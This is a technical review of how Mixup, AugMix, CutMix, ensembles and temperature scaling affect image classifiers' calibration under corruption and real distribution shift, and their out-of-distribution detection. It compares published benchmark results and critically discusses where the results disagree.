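On the photographs, deep ensembles of ten networks had the lowest ECE under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the improvement. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensembles' larger size doesn't explain their advantage. More likely, ensembles do better because averaging lowers confidence only where the members disagree, and they probably disagree more on distorted images. If so, an ensemble's confidence can fall as the shift grows, whereas a fixed temperature doesn't adjust to the shift.

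### Mixup ensembles on corrupted images

Mixup made ensembles several times worse calibrated on clean CIFAR images, but Wen and colleagues found that it improved their calibration on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The table gives accuracy and then ECE, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. CAMixup is their variant that applies Mixup only to classes on which the network is not underconfident.

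| Ensemble and dataset | Standard training | Mixup | CAMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10-C | 77.5%, 12.9% | 80.0%, 9.3% | 81.1%, 9.7% |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100-C | 54.1%, 19.1% | 59.3%, 8.8% | 59.7%, 8.9% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10-C | 76.8%, 9.8% | 83.3%, 8.0% | 83.0%, 4.4% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100-C | 54.1%, 13.8% | 61.0%, 8.9% | 59.2%, 8.6% |

Mixup lowered ECE in every row. Wen and colleagues argue that networks become more overconfident as corruption gets worse, and that Mixup's push towards underconfidence offsets this. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation well. Both Mixup ensembles had a slightly lower ECE on corrupted images than on clean ones (8.8% against 9.7% for BatchEnsemble, and 8.9% against 9.4% for the deep ensemble), even though their accuracy was more than 20 points lower.

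Higher accuracy also contributed to the drop in ECE. With BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100-C, Mixup raised accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered ECE by 10.3 points. If the original calibration error was all overconfidence, the accuracy gain alone would account for about half of that drop.

On corrupted images, CAMixup ensembles were about as well calibrated as Mixup ensembles in three rows, and in the fourth their ECE was little more than half of Mixup's. They might have been expected to do worse, because they were much less underconfident on clean images. The Mixup deep ensemble may have been so underconfident on CIFAR-10 that mild corruption did not fully offset it.

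Other mixing methods seem to have this problem too. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports an ECE of 20.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 21.9% on CIFAR-100-C for an 18-layer network trained with NoisyMix, a method that combines mixing with added noise. Training against small worst-case changes in the training data, the paper's remedy, cut ECE to 7.8% and 13.0%. Accuracy changed by at most a quarter of a point, so the improvement must have come from the confidences. The paper also found that stronger mixing can greatly increase ECE on corrupted images, which makes underconfidence the likely cause.

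### AugMix and its combination with Mixup

AugMix reduces overconfidence under corruption in a different way, by keeping the network accurate. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Make three altered copies of an image, each with a chain of one to three random operations such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. Average the three copies with random weights.
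3. Blend the result with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Do this twice for each image, and penalize the network if its predictions for the original and the two blends differ.

Everything in the blend comes from one image, so the label stays one-hot. Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur, and changes of brightness or contrast because the network would otherwise have trained on corruptions that the benchmark uses for testing.

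Averaged over four kinds of network, the error rate on CIFAR-10-C was 29.0% with standard training, 23.5% with Mixup, 30.3% with CutMix and 12.5% with AugMix. On CIFAR-100-C, the rates were 55.6%, 52.6%, 55.5% and 38.3%, in the same order. AugMix also lowered the calibration error of a ResNeXt on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. Calibration error here is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

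Wen and colleagues then combined the two methods by applying Mixup to images that AugMix had already altered. The table gives the percent ECE on clean images, then on corrupted ones.

| Ensemble and dataset | AugMix | AugMix and Mixup | AugMix and CAMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 1.02, 2.6 | 1.71, 2.8 | 0.45, 2.4 |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 2.96, 7.1 | 4.19, 4.8 | 2.35, 4.4 |
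| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 0.59, 3.3 | 2.71, 4.3 | 1.89, 4.7 |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 5.13, 6.7 | 6.86, 7.6 | 5.29, 5.9 |

When BatchEnsemble was trained with AugMix, adding Mixup reduced corrupted ECE from 7.1% to 4.8% on CIFAR-100-C but raised it from 2.6% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10-C. The rise is too small to matter, since corrupted ECE varied by 0.3 points or more between runs in the researchers' similar experiments without AugMix. AugMix may have already removed most of the overconfidence on CIFAR-10-C, leaving Mixup little to correct, which would explain the difference between the datasets.

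Adding Mixup to deep ensembles made calibration worse on both clean and corrupted images, probably because averaging separately trained networks already lowers confidence enough. Mixup still raised accuracy on corrupted images in all four rows, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

None of these ensembles used temperature scaling. In a separate test by Wen and colleagues, adding temperature scaling to CAMixup did not improve calibration on corrupted images.

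### Mixup after temperature scaling

RegMixup trains on mixed and unmixed images together. The tests published with it come closer to showing what Mixup adds once each network has its own temperature. They include CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer test sets of ordinary photographs from the CIFAR-10 classes. Mixup used α = 0.3, the value that gave good accuracy. The table lists adaptive ECE after temperature scaling, in percent.

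| Test set | WideResNet: standard | WideResNet: Mixup | WideResNet: AugMix | ResNet-50: standard | ResNet-50: Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 12.62 | 7.93 | 4.56 | 12.29 | 10.75 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.13 | 4.39 | 3.23 | 4.36 | 5.72 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 8.81 | 7.44 | 8.33 | 8.89 | 10.59 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 9.94 | 10.45 | 12.15 | 19.76 | 12.63 |

Mixup beat standard training in four of the eight comparisons. With the WideResNet, it cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 12.62% to 7.93% but raised the error on CIFAR-10.1 from 4.13% to 4.39%. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so a difference of 0.26 points could easily be chance. With the ResNet-50, Mixup raised the error on CIFAR-10.1 by 1.4 points, which is somewhat less likely to be chance.

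Leftover underconfidence can't easily explain the gain on CIFAR-10-C. The fitted temperatures for the Mixup networks on CIFAR-10 were 0.73 and 0.82, which means they were underconfident before temperature scaling raised their confidence. They still did better than the standard networks on corrupted images, so something else about Mixup helped, perhaps higher accuracy.

The WideResNet's 7.93% could be a copying error, because the same figure appears in the table of results before temperature scaling, and a temperature of 0.73 should have changed it. The gap in ordinary ECE after scaling is similar, with 12.64% for standard training and 7.54% for Mixup, so the conclusion probably holds.

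On ImageNet, results before and after scaling are available for four shifted test sets. They are for a ResNet-50, with α = 0.1 for Mixup, and are again adaptive ECE in percent.

| Test set | Before scaling: standard, Mixup | After scaling: standard, Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (no shift) | 4.90, 2.28 | 1.81, 1.29 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 9.58, 6.46 | 4.13, 4.28 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 20.48, 14.70 | 13.56, 12.08 |
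| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 22.94, 18.26 | 14.48, 15.26 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong) | 52.30, 47.41 | 44.90, 44.63 |

Before temperature scaling, Mixup was ahead by 3 to 6 points on every shifted set. After scaling, it was ahead by 1.5 points on ImageNet-R, about level on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, and behind by 0.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Nearly all of its advantage had come from its lower confidence before scaling, much as in the made-up example. Both networks still had calibration errors of about 45 points on ImageNet-A after scaling, so a temperature fitted on clean data can do little under a severe shift.

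AugMix had by far the lowest error on CIFAR-10-C but the highest of the three WideResNets on CIFAR-100-C. It needed its own training procedure to reach a reasonable accuracy, so its networks differed from the others in more than the augmentation. On all four shifted ImageNet sets, its scaled error was 0.2 to 2.3 points lower than that of standard training.

### Synthetic corruption and real shift compared

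Synthetic corruption is convenient because the original labels still apply, but a method can do well on artificial blur and badly on images from a new hospital. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Mixup and AugMix on both synthetic corruption and real shift. The real shifts came from three datasets in the WILDS collection. Camelyon17 has images of tumour and normal tissue from different hospitals, iWildCam has animal photographs from automatic cameras in different places, and FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years.

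The networks were mostly DenseNet-121s, and Mixup used α = 0.3. Each cell gives accuracy, then raw and scaled ECE, in percent.

| Test set | Standard training | Mixup | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.1; 23.5, 17.2 | 75.4; 14.8, 17.8 | 82.5; 11.0, 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 48.4; 41.2, 13.3 | 53.4; 12.4, 16.3 | 59.9; 16.1, 7.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 24.3; 25.8, 36.2 | 26.3; 11.8, 16.8 | 14.5; 22.6, 12.0 |
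| Camelyon17 | 86.8; 12.2, 6.2 | 88.3; 2.6, 2.1 | 71.0; 17.0, 8.2 |
| iWildCam | 77.5; 15.0, 3.6 | 75.9; 3.5, 3.9 | 49.1; 22.2, 3.4 |
| FMoW | 52.3; 41.9, 5.7 | 51.5; 25.2, 5.5 | 27.5; 48.7, 3.1 |

Mixup had a lower raw ECE than standard training on all six test sets, often by a wide margin. On CIFAR-100-C, the standard network's average confidence was about 90%, but it was right less than half the time, so Mixup had plenty of overconfidence to offset.

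Mixup had a lower ECE than the standard network on both CIFAR sets before temperature scaling, but a higher one afterward. Scaling lowered the standard network's ECE and raised Mixup's from 14.8% to 17.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 12.4% to 16.3% on CIFAR-100-C. This is what cancellation predicts, because the temperature removed an underconfidence that was an error on clean images but useful on corrupted ones. The correction by Carratino and colleagues, which raises the confidence of Mixup networks at test time, had similarly worsened calibration on corrupted images.

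The CIFAR-10-C result conflicts with the RegMixup tests, where Mixup with the same α stayed ahead after temperature scaling. The two sets of experiments used different networks and versions of ECE, and no experiment has shown which difference explains the conflict. The scaled result for Tiny-ImageNet-C is not reliable evidence, because temperature scaling also raised the standard network's ECE on clean Tiny-ImageNet from 8.3% to 15.0%, which a well-fitted temperature should not do.

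On the real shifts, Mixup after scaling was clearly better than standard training only on Camelyon17, where it was also slightly more accurate. On the other two datasets, it was within 0.3 points of standard training. Blending images was not essential even on Camelyon17, since dual focal loss, which gives less weight to confident predictions, reached almost the same ECE as Mixup (2.7% raw and 2.1% scaled).

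AugMix had the best accuracy and scaled ECE of the three on the CIFAR sets, but it lost 16 points of accuracy on Camelyon17, 28 on iWildCam and 25 on FMoW, which are real shifts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that aggressive augmentation does well on synthetic data and poorly on real data. That conclusion is too broad, because AugMix also lost 10 points of accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet-C, which is synthetic, and did slightly better than standard training on the shifted ImageNet sets in the RegMixup tests. The researchers ran AugMix with its default settings, which may have suited these datasets badly. Tissue and satellite images may also depend on colours and details that AugMix alters.

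After scaling, AugMix had the lowest ECE of the three methods on FMoW, at 3.1%, although it misclassified almost three quarters of the images. Its confidence was about as low as its accuracy, so it was well calibrated but too inaccurate for most uses.

At least on CIFAR-10, a network doesn't have to be underconfident on clean images to be reasonably calibrated on corrupted ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues showed this with a training method they propose. They suspected that networks rely too much on fine detail, which corruption changes easily, so they removed it from 5% of the training images. This alone gave a ResNet-50 an ECE of 9.8% on CIFAR-10-C but 11.5% on clean CIFAR-10, where the network was underconfident. When they also changed each training step so that, to a first approximation, it would not worsen calibration on the unaltered training images, ECE fell to 0.65% on clean images and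 6.8% on corrupted ones.

### Label smoothing and ensembles on eight tasks

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest study of real shift, training 420 models for eight tasks. They did not include Mixup, but they tested other ways of discouraging confident predictions. The shifts included mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain, images from wildlife cameras in new locations, and drawings in place of photographs.

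Among models trained from scratch without post-hoc correction, those trained with both label smoothing (ε = 0.05) and an entropy penalty had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, and about half the ECE of standard training on two of them. Neither method was as reliable alone. After temperature scaling or a similar correction, no training method consistently beat standard training. Similarly, Mixup had a large advantage on ImageNet before scaling, but it mostly disappeared afterward.

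For single models, the best remedy was to add unrelated images to the data used to fit the correction. Roschewitz and colleagues added texture images equal in number to about a tenth of the calibration set. With these images, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a more elaborate method designed for the purpose. But it sometimes made calibration on familiar images much worse, presumably because the extra images push the temperature up, which lowers confidence everywhere.

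Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever correction the researchers used. Fitting temperatures before averaging worked better than fitting one afterwards on shifted images, but generally not on familiar ones. A simple explanation is that two errors offset each other under shift. An ensemble of calibrated models is underconfident on familiar images, and shift pushes it towards overconfidence. The texture images often made ensembles' calibration worse even under shift, perhaps because the images and averaging together lowered confidence too far.

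*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in satellite images but little benefit from ensembles. The study trained only a final linear layer on each of 16 pretrained networks and added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. As clouds thickened, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5, and almost every model became increasingly overconfident. Neither a temperature fitted on 400 clean images nor an ensemble counteracted this. The ensemble members shared a frozen network and differed only in the last layer, so they may have disagreed too little to help. Replacing the linear layer with one based on Gaussian processes roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

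More flexible corrections may do better than a single temperature. *TrustMix* (2026), which is unrelated to Mixup despite its name, describes a correction fitted only on clean data. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images at the highest corruption severity, the correction had the lowest ECE or tied for the lowest, and it remained competitive on clean images. It improved cross-entropy less consistently.

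### Underconfidence in newer networks

Networks trained with heavy mixing are no longer the only ones that are underconfident on clean images. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer ImageNet classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs. The newer ones were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older vision transformer.

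On ImageNet-C, the older networks' ECE rose with severity, while the newer networks' ECE fell even as they made more mistakes. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, where ECE dropped by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 for the older ones. Hekler and colleagues attribute this to the newer networks' underconfidence offsetting the overconfidence caused by the shift. Wen and colleagues had given the same explanation for Mixup. The severity at which the two errors cancel varied between networks, and ConvNeXt was still underconfident under severe corruption.

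Temperature scaling therefore has a drawback for these networks. On clean images, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, but it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5. Fitting a temperature is still worthwhile when most images will be familiar. If severe shifts are likely, it makes sense to compare the scaled and unscaled networks on shifted images first.

Soft labels may have caused the underconfidence, but Hekler and colleagues did not test this. They name data augmentation, regularization, network design, and the amount and variety of pretraining data as possible causes. When they fine-tuned the networks on photographs of skin lesions, the pattern disappeared and ECE again rose with corruption, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet comes from how the networks were trained, particularly from pretraining on very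 large collections of similar images, and not from their design. Separating the effect of pretraining from that of augmentation would require training the same network with and without each, which they considered too large a project for their study.

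## Two 2019 experiments on out-of-distribution detection that disagree

Out-of-distribution (OOD) images belong to none of the classes, unlike corrupted and shifted images. In May 2019, two groups published nearly opposite results on whether Mixup helps to detect OOD images. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that Mixup made them easier to detect, especially random noise. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, found that it made detection no better than guessing on average and, for noise, far worse than guessing.

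### Unseen classes and noise on STL-10

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained the VGG-16 network on STL-10, using α = 0.4 for Mixup. They tested it on two kinds of OOD input: images from ImageNet classes that STL-10 does not contain, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. They compared Mixup with standard training, temperature scaling of a standard network, and MC-dropout averaged over ten predictions.

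The Mixup network was noticeably less confident than the standard one on both kinds of input. Compared with the Mixup network, the temperature-scaled network was less confident on the unseen classes but much more confident on noise. The table gives the AUROC in percent, where 50 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Method | Unseen ImageNet classes | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.57 | 73.28 |
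| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.28 | 95.93 |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| MC-dropout | 78.93 | 70.57 |

Mixup did best in both columns. Its gain of 2.7 points on unseen classes is modest and could be due to chance, since the researchers did not report how much the figures vary between training runs. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gain of almost 23 points on noise.

The temperature scaling results are strange. AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores are ordered, so to lower it from 80.57% to 56.2%, scaling would have to reverse the order of at least 24% of familiar–OOD pairs. A single temperature can reorder some images, but a change this large would be surprising. Thulasidasan and colleagues say scaling makes familiar and OOD images harder to tell apart because it lowers confidence on both, but lower confidence alone wouldn't reduce AUROC. Something else may have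 differed between the two networks. The comparison between Mixup and standard training doesn't depend on these figures.

A further experiment tested images between real ones and pure noise by moving STL-10 images further and further in random directions. This gradually took them outside the region that the training images enclose, where Mixup never trains the network. The standard network's confidence fell at first and then rose again as the images became unrecognizable, so a detector with a fixed threshold would have accepted some of the worst ones. The Mixup network's confidence fell more gradually, roughly in step with its accuracy. At a large perturbation, it was still right about 25% of the time, while the standard network had fallen to 10%, the level of chance. This agrees with the good result on noise, but both results come from the same kind of network and the same dataset.

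### Seven OOD sets on CIFAR-100

Yun and colleagues used a much larger network, PyramidNet-200, and trained it on CIFAR-100. They compared standard training with Mixup, CutMix and Cutout, which blacks out a square patch of each training image without changing the label. They trained Mixup networks with α = 0.5 and α = 1. The detection test probably used the α = 1 network, which was slightly more accurate.

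Their OOD images came from seven sets. Five contained photographs from Tiny-ImageNet and two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN. Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN each supplied a cropped and a resized set. The remaining two of the seven sets were uniform noise and Gaussian noise. The detection score was the maximum softmax probability, without temperature scaling. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the sets in each column, and then the average FPR95. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

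| Training method | Five photograph sets | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | All seven | FPR95, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.2 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 87.3 | 73.7 |
| Mixup | 64.1 | 0.8 | 23.4 | 49.3 | 88.2 |
| Cutout | 84.2 | 35.6 | 24.3 | 68.7 | 81.2 |
| CutMix | 92.3 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 94.4 | 31.0 |

Mixup's AUROC of 0.8% on uniform noise means that almost every noise image got a higher confidence than almost every real test image. Confidence separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong order, so a detector that flagged the most confident images instead of the least confident would have had an AUROC of 99.2%.

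The two noise sets account for nearly 60% of Mixup's drop in the seven-set average. Without them, the drop would be 22 points instead of 38, which is still large. Cutout, in contrast, did almost all of its damage on noise and lost only 2 points on photographs.

Although the network trained with Mixup was worse at detection, it classified more accurately. At α = 1, Mixup reduced the test error on CIFAR-100 from 16.45% to 15.63%.

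The results also suggest that soft labels alone don't explain Mixup's poor detection. Yun and colleagues drew CutMix's mixing weight from the uniform distribution, as Mixup does at α = 1. If the Mixup network in the detection test used that value, the two methods had almost the same distribution of soft labels but opposite effects on detection. Cutout uses one-hot labels and still did badly on noise. The way Mixup changes the image therefore seems to matter. Yun and colleagues call Mixup's overlays locally ambiguous and unnatural, whereas each part of a CutMix image is an ordinary piece of a photograph. They used this to explain Mixup's poor results at locating objects, but did not test whether it also explains poor OOD detection.

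### Why noise results can swing so widely

The standard network's results suggest that noise is an unreliable test. On uniform noise, its AUROC was a respectable 89.2%, but its FPR95 was 100%, meaning that it accepted essentially every noise image at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The noise images must therefore have had lower confidences than most familiar images, but higher than the lowest 5% of them.

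One would expect this if the network gave all the noise images similar outputs. Unlike photographs of different scenes, images of random noise differ only in details that a classifier largely averages away, so a set of thousands may behave a bit like a single image repeated thousands of times. If the network's confidence on these images happens to be low, the AUROC is near 100%, and if it is high, the AUROC is near 0. Small differences in training could then produce very large differences in the AUROC.

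If this is right, the most extreme figures from both groups, 95.93% and 0.8%, deserve less weight than the figures for photographs. The groups still disagree on photographs, where one experiment found a gain of 2.7 points and the other found a loss of 22.

### Whether Mixup raised confidence on OOD images

Yun and colleagues concluded that Mixup and Cutout produce more overconfident predictions on OOD images than standard training does. Their figures don't establish that, because AUROC depends on how confidence on OOD images compares with confidence on familiar ones. Mixup could have lowered confidence on OOD images but worsened detection by lowering confidence on familiar images more, as in the earlier example with three familiar and two OOD images.

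Mixup could plausibly have this effect on real networks. Standard training pushes confidence on clear, familiar images almost to 1, well above the confidence on most other images. Mixup's soft labels discourage such high confidence, so confidence on familiar images has the most room to fall. Whether the AUROC falls then depends on how much confidence drops on OOD images, which the Mixup rule doesn't determine. On STL-10, confidence apparently dropped more on the OOD images.

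### Differences between the two experiments

The two designs differ in nearly everything except the detection score. The AUROC rows give the results for photographs and then for noise.

| | Thulasidasan and colleagues | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-16 | PyramidNet-200 |
| Training data | STL-10: 10 classes, 96 × 96 pixels | CIFAR-100: 100 classes, 32 × 32 pixels |
| Mixing strength α | 0.4 | 0.5 or 1 |
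| OOD photographs | ImageNet classes not in STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet, LSUN, iSUN |
| Noise | Gaussian | Uniform and Gaussian |
| Detection score | Confidence | Confidence |
| Standard AUROC | 80.6, 73.3 | 86.2, 90.0 |
| Mixup AUROC | 83.3, 95.9 | 64.1, 12.1 |

The mixing strength, α, is an obvious possible cause of the disagreement. A larger α lowers confidence on familiar images more, which can make detection worse. The number of classes could matter too. A CIFAR-100 classifier has many similar classes, so it is unsure about more of its familiar images, and Mixup may lower its confidence on these to the level of OOD images.

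The two experiments also used different kinds of OOD photographs. STL-10's images themselves come from ImageNet, so the unseen classes may have looked much like the training images in style. Yun and colleagues used images from other collections, which had been either cropped or resized. Mixup's AUROC was 72% and 76% on the two cropped sets but only 57% to 59% on the three resized ones, although the standard network did almost equally well on both kinds. So the Mixup network may have been reacting to fine image texture as well as to what the pictures showed.

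Finally, Mixup had more room to help on STL-10, particularly on noise, where the standard network started at 73% instead of 90%.

Neither group tested any of these explanations. Each trained on one dataset with one type of network, and neither reported detection results for more than one α. A simple check would have been to train the same network on CIFAR-100 at several values of α and repeat the detection test on each.

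### A smaller network on the same seven kinds of OOD data

The closest early follow-up is in *AlignMixup* (2021), which proposes lining up the features of two images before mixing them. It compares this method with ordinary Mixup and CutMix on CIFAR-100, using an 18-layer ResNet. The OOD sets were the same five photograph sets and two kinds of noise, and α was 2, higher than in either 2019 experiment. The table gives AUROC in percent.

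| OOD set | Standard | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 47.1 | 59.3 | 63.1 |
| LSUN, resized | 73.3 | 66.5 | 77.4 |
| iSUN | 72.3 | 63.0 | 76.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, cropped | 64.8 | 62.8 | 84.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, resized | 70.6 | 63.8 | 79.4 |
| Uniform noise | 75.3 | 67.9 | 80.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 64.3 | 65.0 | 79.0 |
| Average | 66.8 | 64.0 | 77.1 |

Mixup did worse than standard training on five of the seven sets, and CutMix did better on all seven. The paper notes that these results agree in direction with those of Yun and colleagues. However, Mixup lost only 3 points on average here, compared with 38 in the 2019 experiment, and its results on noise were unremarkable.

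This counts against α as the whole explanation, because α = 2 should have been the worst case if more mixing always did more damage. The network, or the way it was trained, probably also affected the size of the damage. But the baseline is weak. The standard network scored below chance on cropped LSUN, where the standard PyramidNet had reached 86.5%, so at least some of these networks were poor detectors even without mixing.

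The same Mixup network was underconfident on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, with an expected calibration error of 18.5%, compared with 10.3% for standard training. It was also worse at recognizing most OOD images. One would expect this combination if Mixup had lowered confidence more on familiar images than on OOD ones, but *AlignMixup* does not report the average confidences on OOD images needed to confirm it.

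Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, compared more mixing methods on three of these sets: cropped LSUN, iSUN and cropped Tiny-ImageNet. They took the figures for standard training, Mixup and CutMix from *AlignMixup*, an earlier paper by the same group, so the two papers together contain only one measurement of Mixup.

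They also introduce their own method, MultiMix, which mixes the network's embeddings of all 128 images in a batch, instead of the pixels of two, and mixes the 128 labels with the same weights. Half of the batches use ordinary Mixup. MultiMix had an AUROC of 82.6% on LSUN, 85.1% on iSUN and 86.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 59.3%, 63.0% and 62.8% for Mixup. Its labels are usually spread over many more classes than Mixup's, so this is further evidence that soft labels need not spoil detection. It is unclear which change helped, because MultiMix differs from Mixup in where it mixes, how many images it mixes and how many blends it makes per batch.

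### A harder test on ImageNet

Most of these experiments used OOD images that look quite unlike the training images. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) objected to this practice because a detector can recognize some of these image sets from local image statistics alone. They built a harder set, ImageNet-O, for classifiers trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed those classes from the larger ImageNet-22K and kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence. From these they picked 2,000 clear photographs by hand.

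Jeong, Cha and colleagues (2023), in *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation*, tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-O and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags, and AUPR is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the share of OOD images in the test, which is about 16.67% for ImageNet-O, whereas its AUROC would be 50%.

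| Training method | AUPR |
|---|---|
| Standard | 16.96% |
| Mixup | 16.30% |
| Mixup with more than two images | 16.87% |
| CutMix | 15.85% |
| CutMix with more than two images | 16.73% |

Neither Mixup nor CutMix helped, and Jeong and colleagues concluded that mixing methods are fragile when the classes change. But all the figures, including the standard network's, are too close to chance to support much of a conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues had measured 16.2% for their own standard ResNet-50, which differs by about 0.8 points from the standard network here, though both were trained without mixing. That difference is larger than the 0.66-point gap between standard training and Mixup, and a little smaller than CutMix's 1.1-point deficit.

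ImageNet-O was also built in a way that leaves little room for a difference to appear. Its images were chosen because a ResNet-50 was confident about them, and other ResNet-50s tend to make the same mistakes. Changing the network had more effect than changing the augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 18.0% for a ResNet-152 and 24.8% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer. DeiT was trained with Mixup, but it also had other heavy augmentation and a very different architecture, so its result can't be credited to Mixup.

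CutMix's large advantage on CIFAR-100 did not carry over to this test, so a ranking of training methods on one set of OOD images may not hold on another. Researchers have since run larger controlled tests, including a comparison of 56 ways of training an ImageNet classifier.

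## Changing Mixup to improve out-of-distribution detection

Several groups have changed Mixup to improve out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Some train only on in-distribution images, while others also use known OOD images.

The main example of the first kind is RegMixup, which trains on mixed and unmixed images together. *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) first examines why ordinary Mixup detects OOD images poorly.

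### High entropy on all images

Their answer is that a Mixup network is unsure about everything. They measured this with the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

With ten classes, the entropy H is at most ln 10 = 2.30, which it reaches when all classes are equally likely. A detector that uses entropy as its score flags the images with the highest entropy. Unlike confidence, entropy depends on all the probabilities, not just the largest. For example, the predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a confidence of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95, so the second image is more likely to be flagged as out-of-distribution.

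Mixup almost never draws a λ of exactly 0 or 1, so the network hardly ever trains on an unmixed image. Pinto and colleagues argue that it therefore learns to make soft predictions for every input. Entropy then rises on both familiar and OOD images, and the entropy values of the two groups overlap.

To illustrate this, they trained a WideResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10, picked 1,000 pairs of images from different classes and made 20 evenly spaced blends of each pair. The standard network's entropy stayed low from one image to the other. The Mixup network had higher entropy at almost every λ, including on images that were barely mixed.

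This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. For the AUROC to fall, entropy has to rise more on familiar images than on OOD ones, and the blends can't show that because they aren't real OOD images.

The temperatures fitted to the same networks also complicate the explanation, because Mixup can evidently harm detection without making a network underconfident. The Mixup networks were underconfident on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 their temperatures were 1.09 and 1.21, which indicates mild overconfidence. The CIFAR-100 Mixup networks still detected OOD images worse than networks with standard training in five of six comparisons.

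### Keeping unmixed images in training

RegMixup adds the Mixup loss to the standard one:

loss = CE(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + η × CE(f(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ)

Here CE is the cross-entropy and f(x) is the predicted probabilities. The first term uses an unmixed image with its one-hot label, and the second uses a blended image with its soft label. Pinto and colleagues set η to 1 and found that its value had little effect on performance.

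The RegMixup paper chose α by accuracy on held-out in-distribution images, without using OOD data. This gave α = 20 for RegMixup on CIFAR-10 and α = 10 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for ordinary Mixup. At α = 20, about four in five values of λ lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so most blends weight the two images almost equally.

Ordinary Mixup can't use such strong mixing without losing accuracy, because the network trains on blended photographs but has to classify normal ones. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, raising α from 0.1 to 20 lowered validation accuracy from 77.1% to 71.5%. RegMixup's first term trains the network on normal photographs, so the blends no longer need to resemble them. On CIFAR-100, raising α from 0.1 to 10 increased the WideResNet's validation accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5% with RegMixup but reduced it from 81.0% to 79.2% with ordinary Mixup.

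Strong mixing may also make it easier to satisfy both terms. At a small α, many blends look almost the same as an unmixed image but have a softer label. A nearly even blend looks clearly different from either original, so the network can be certain about unmixed images and unsure about blends. In the experiment with 1,000 pairs, RegMixup's entropy was low near both original images and high between them. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the strong blends act as stand-ins for OOD images.

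### RegMixup's detection results

The table gives the AUROC in percent for WideResNets, averaged over five training runs. SNGP (spectrally normalized Gaussian process) limits how much each layer can stretch distances between inputs and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Each deep ensemble has five networks.

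| Familiar and OOD images | Standard | Mixup | RegMixup | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 89.63 | 90.61 | 91.25 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 96.00 | 87.53 | 96.72 | 95.25 | 97.53 |
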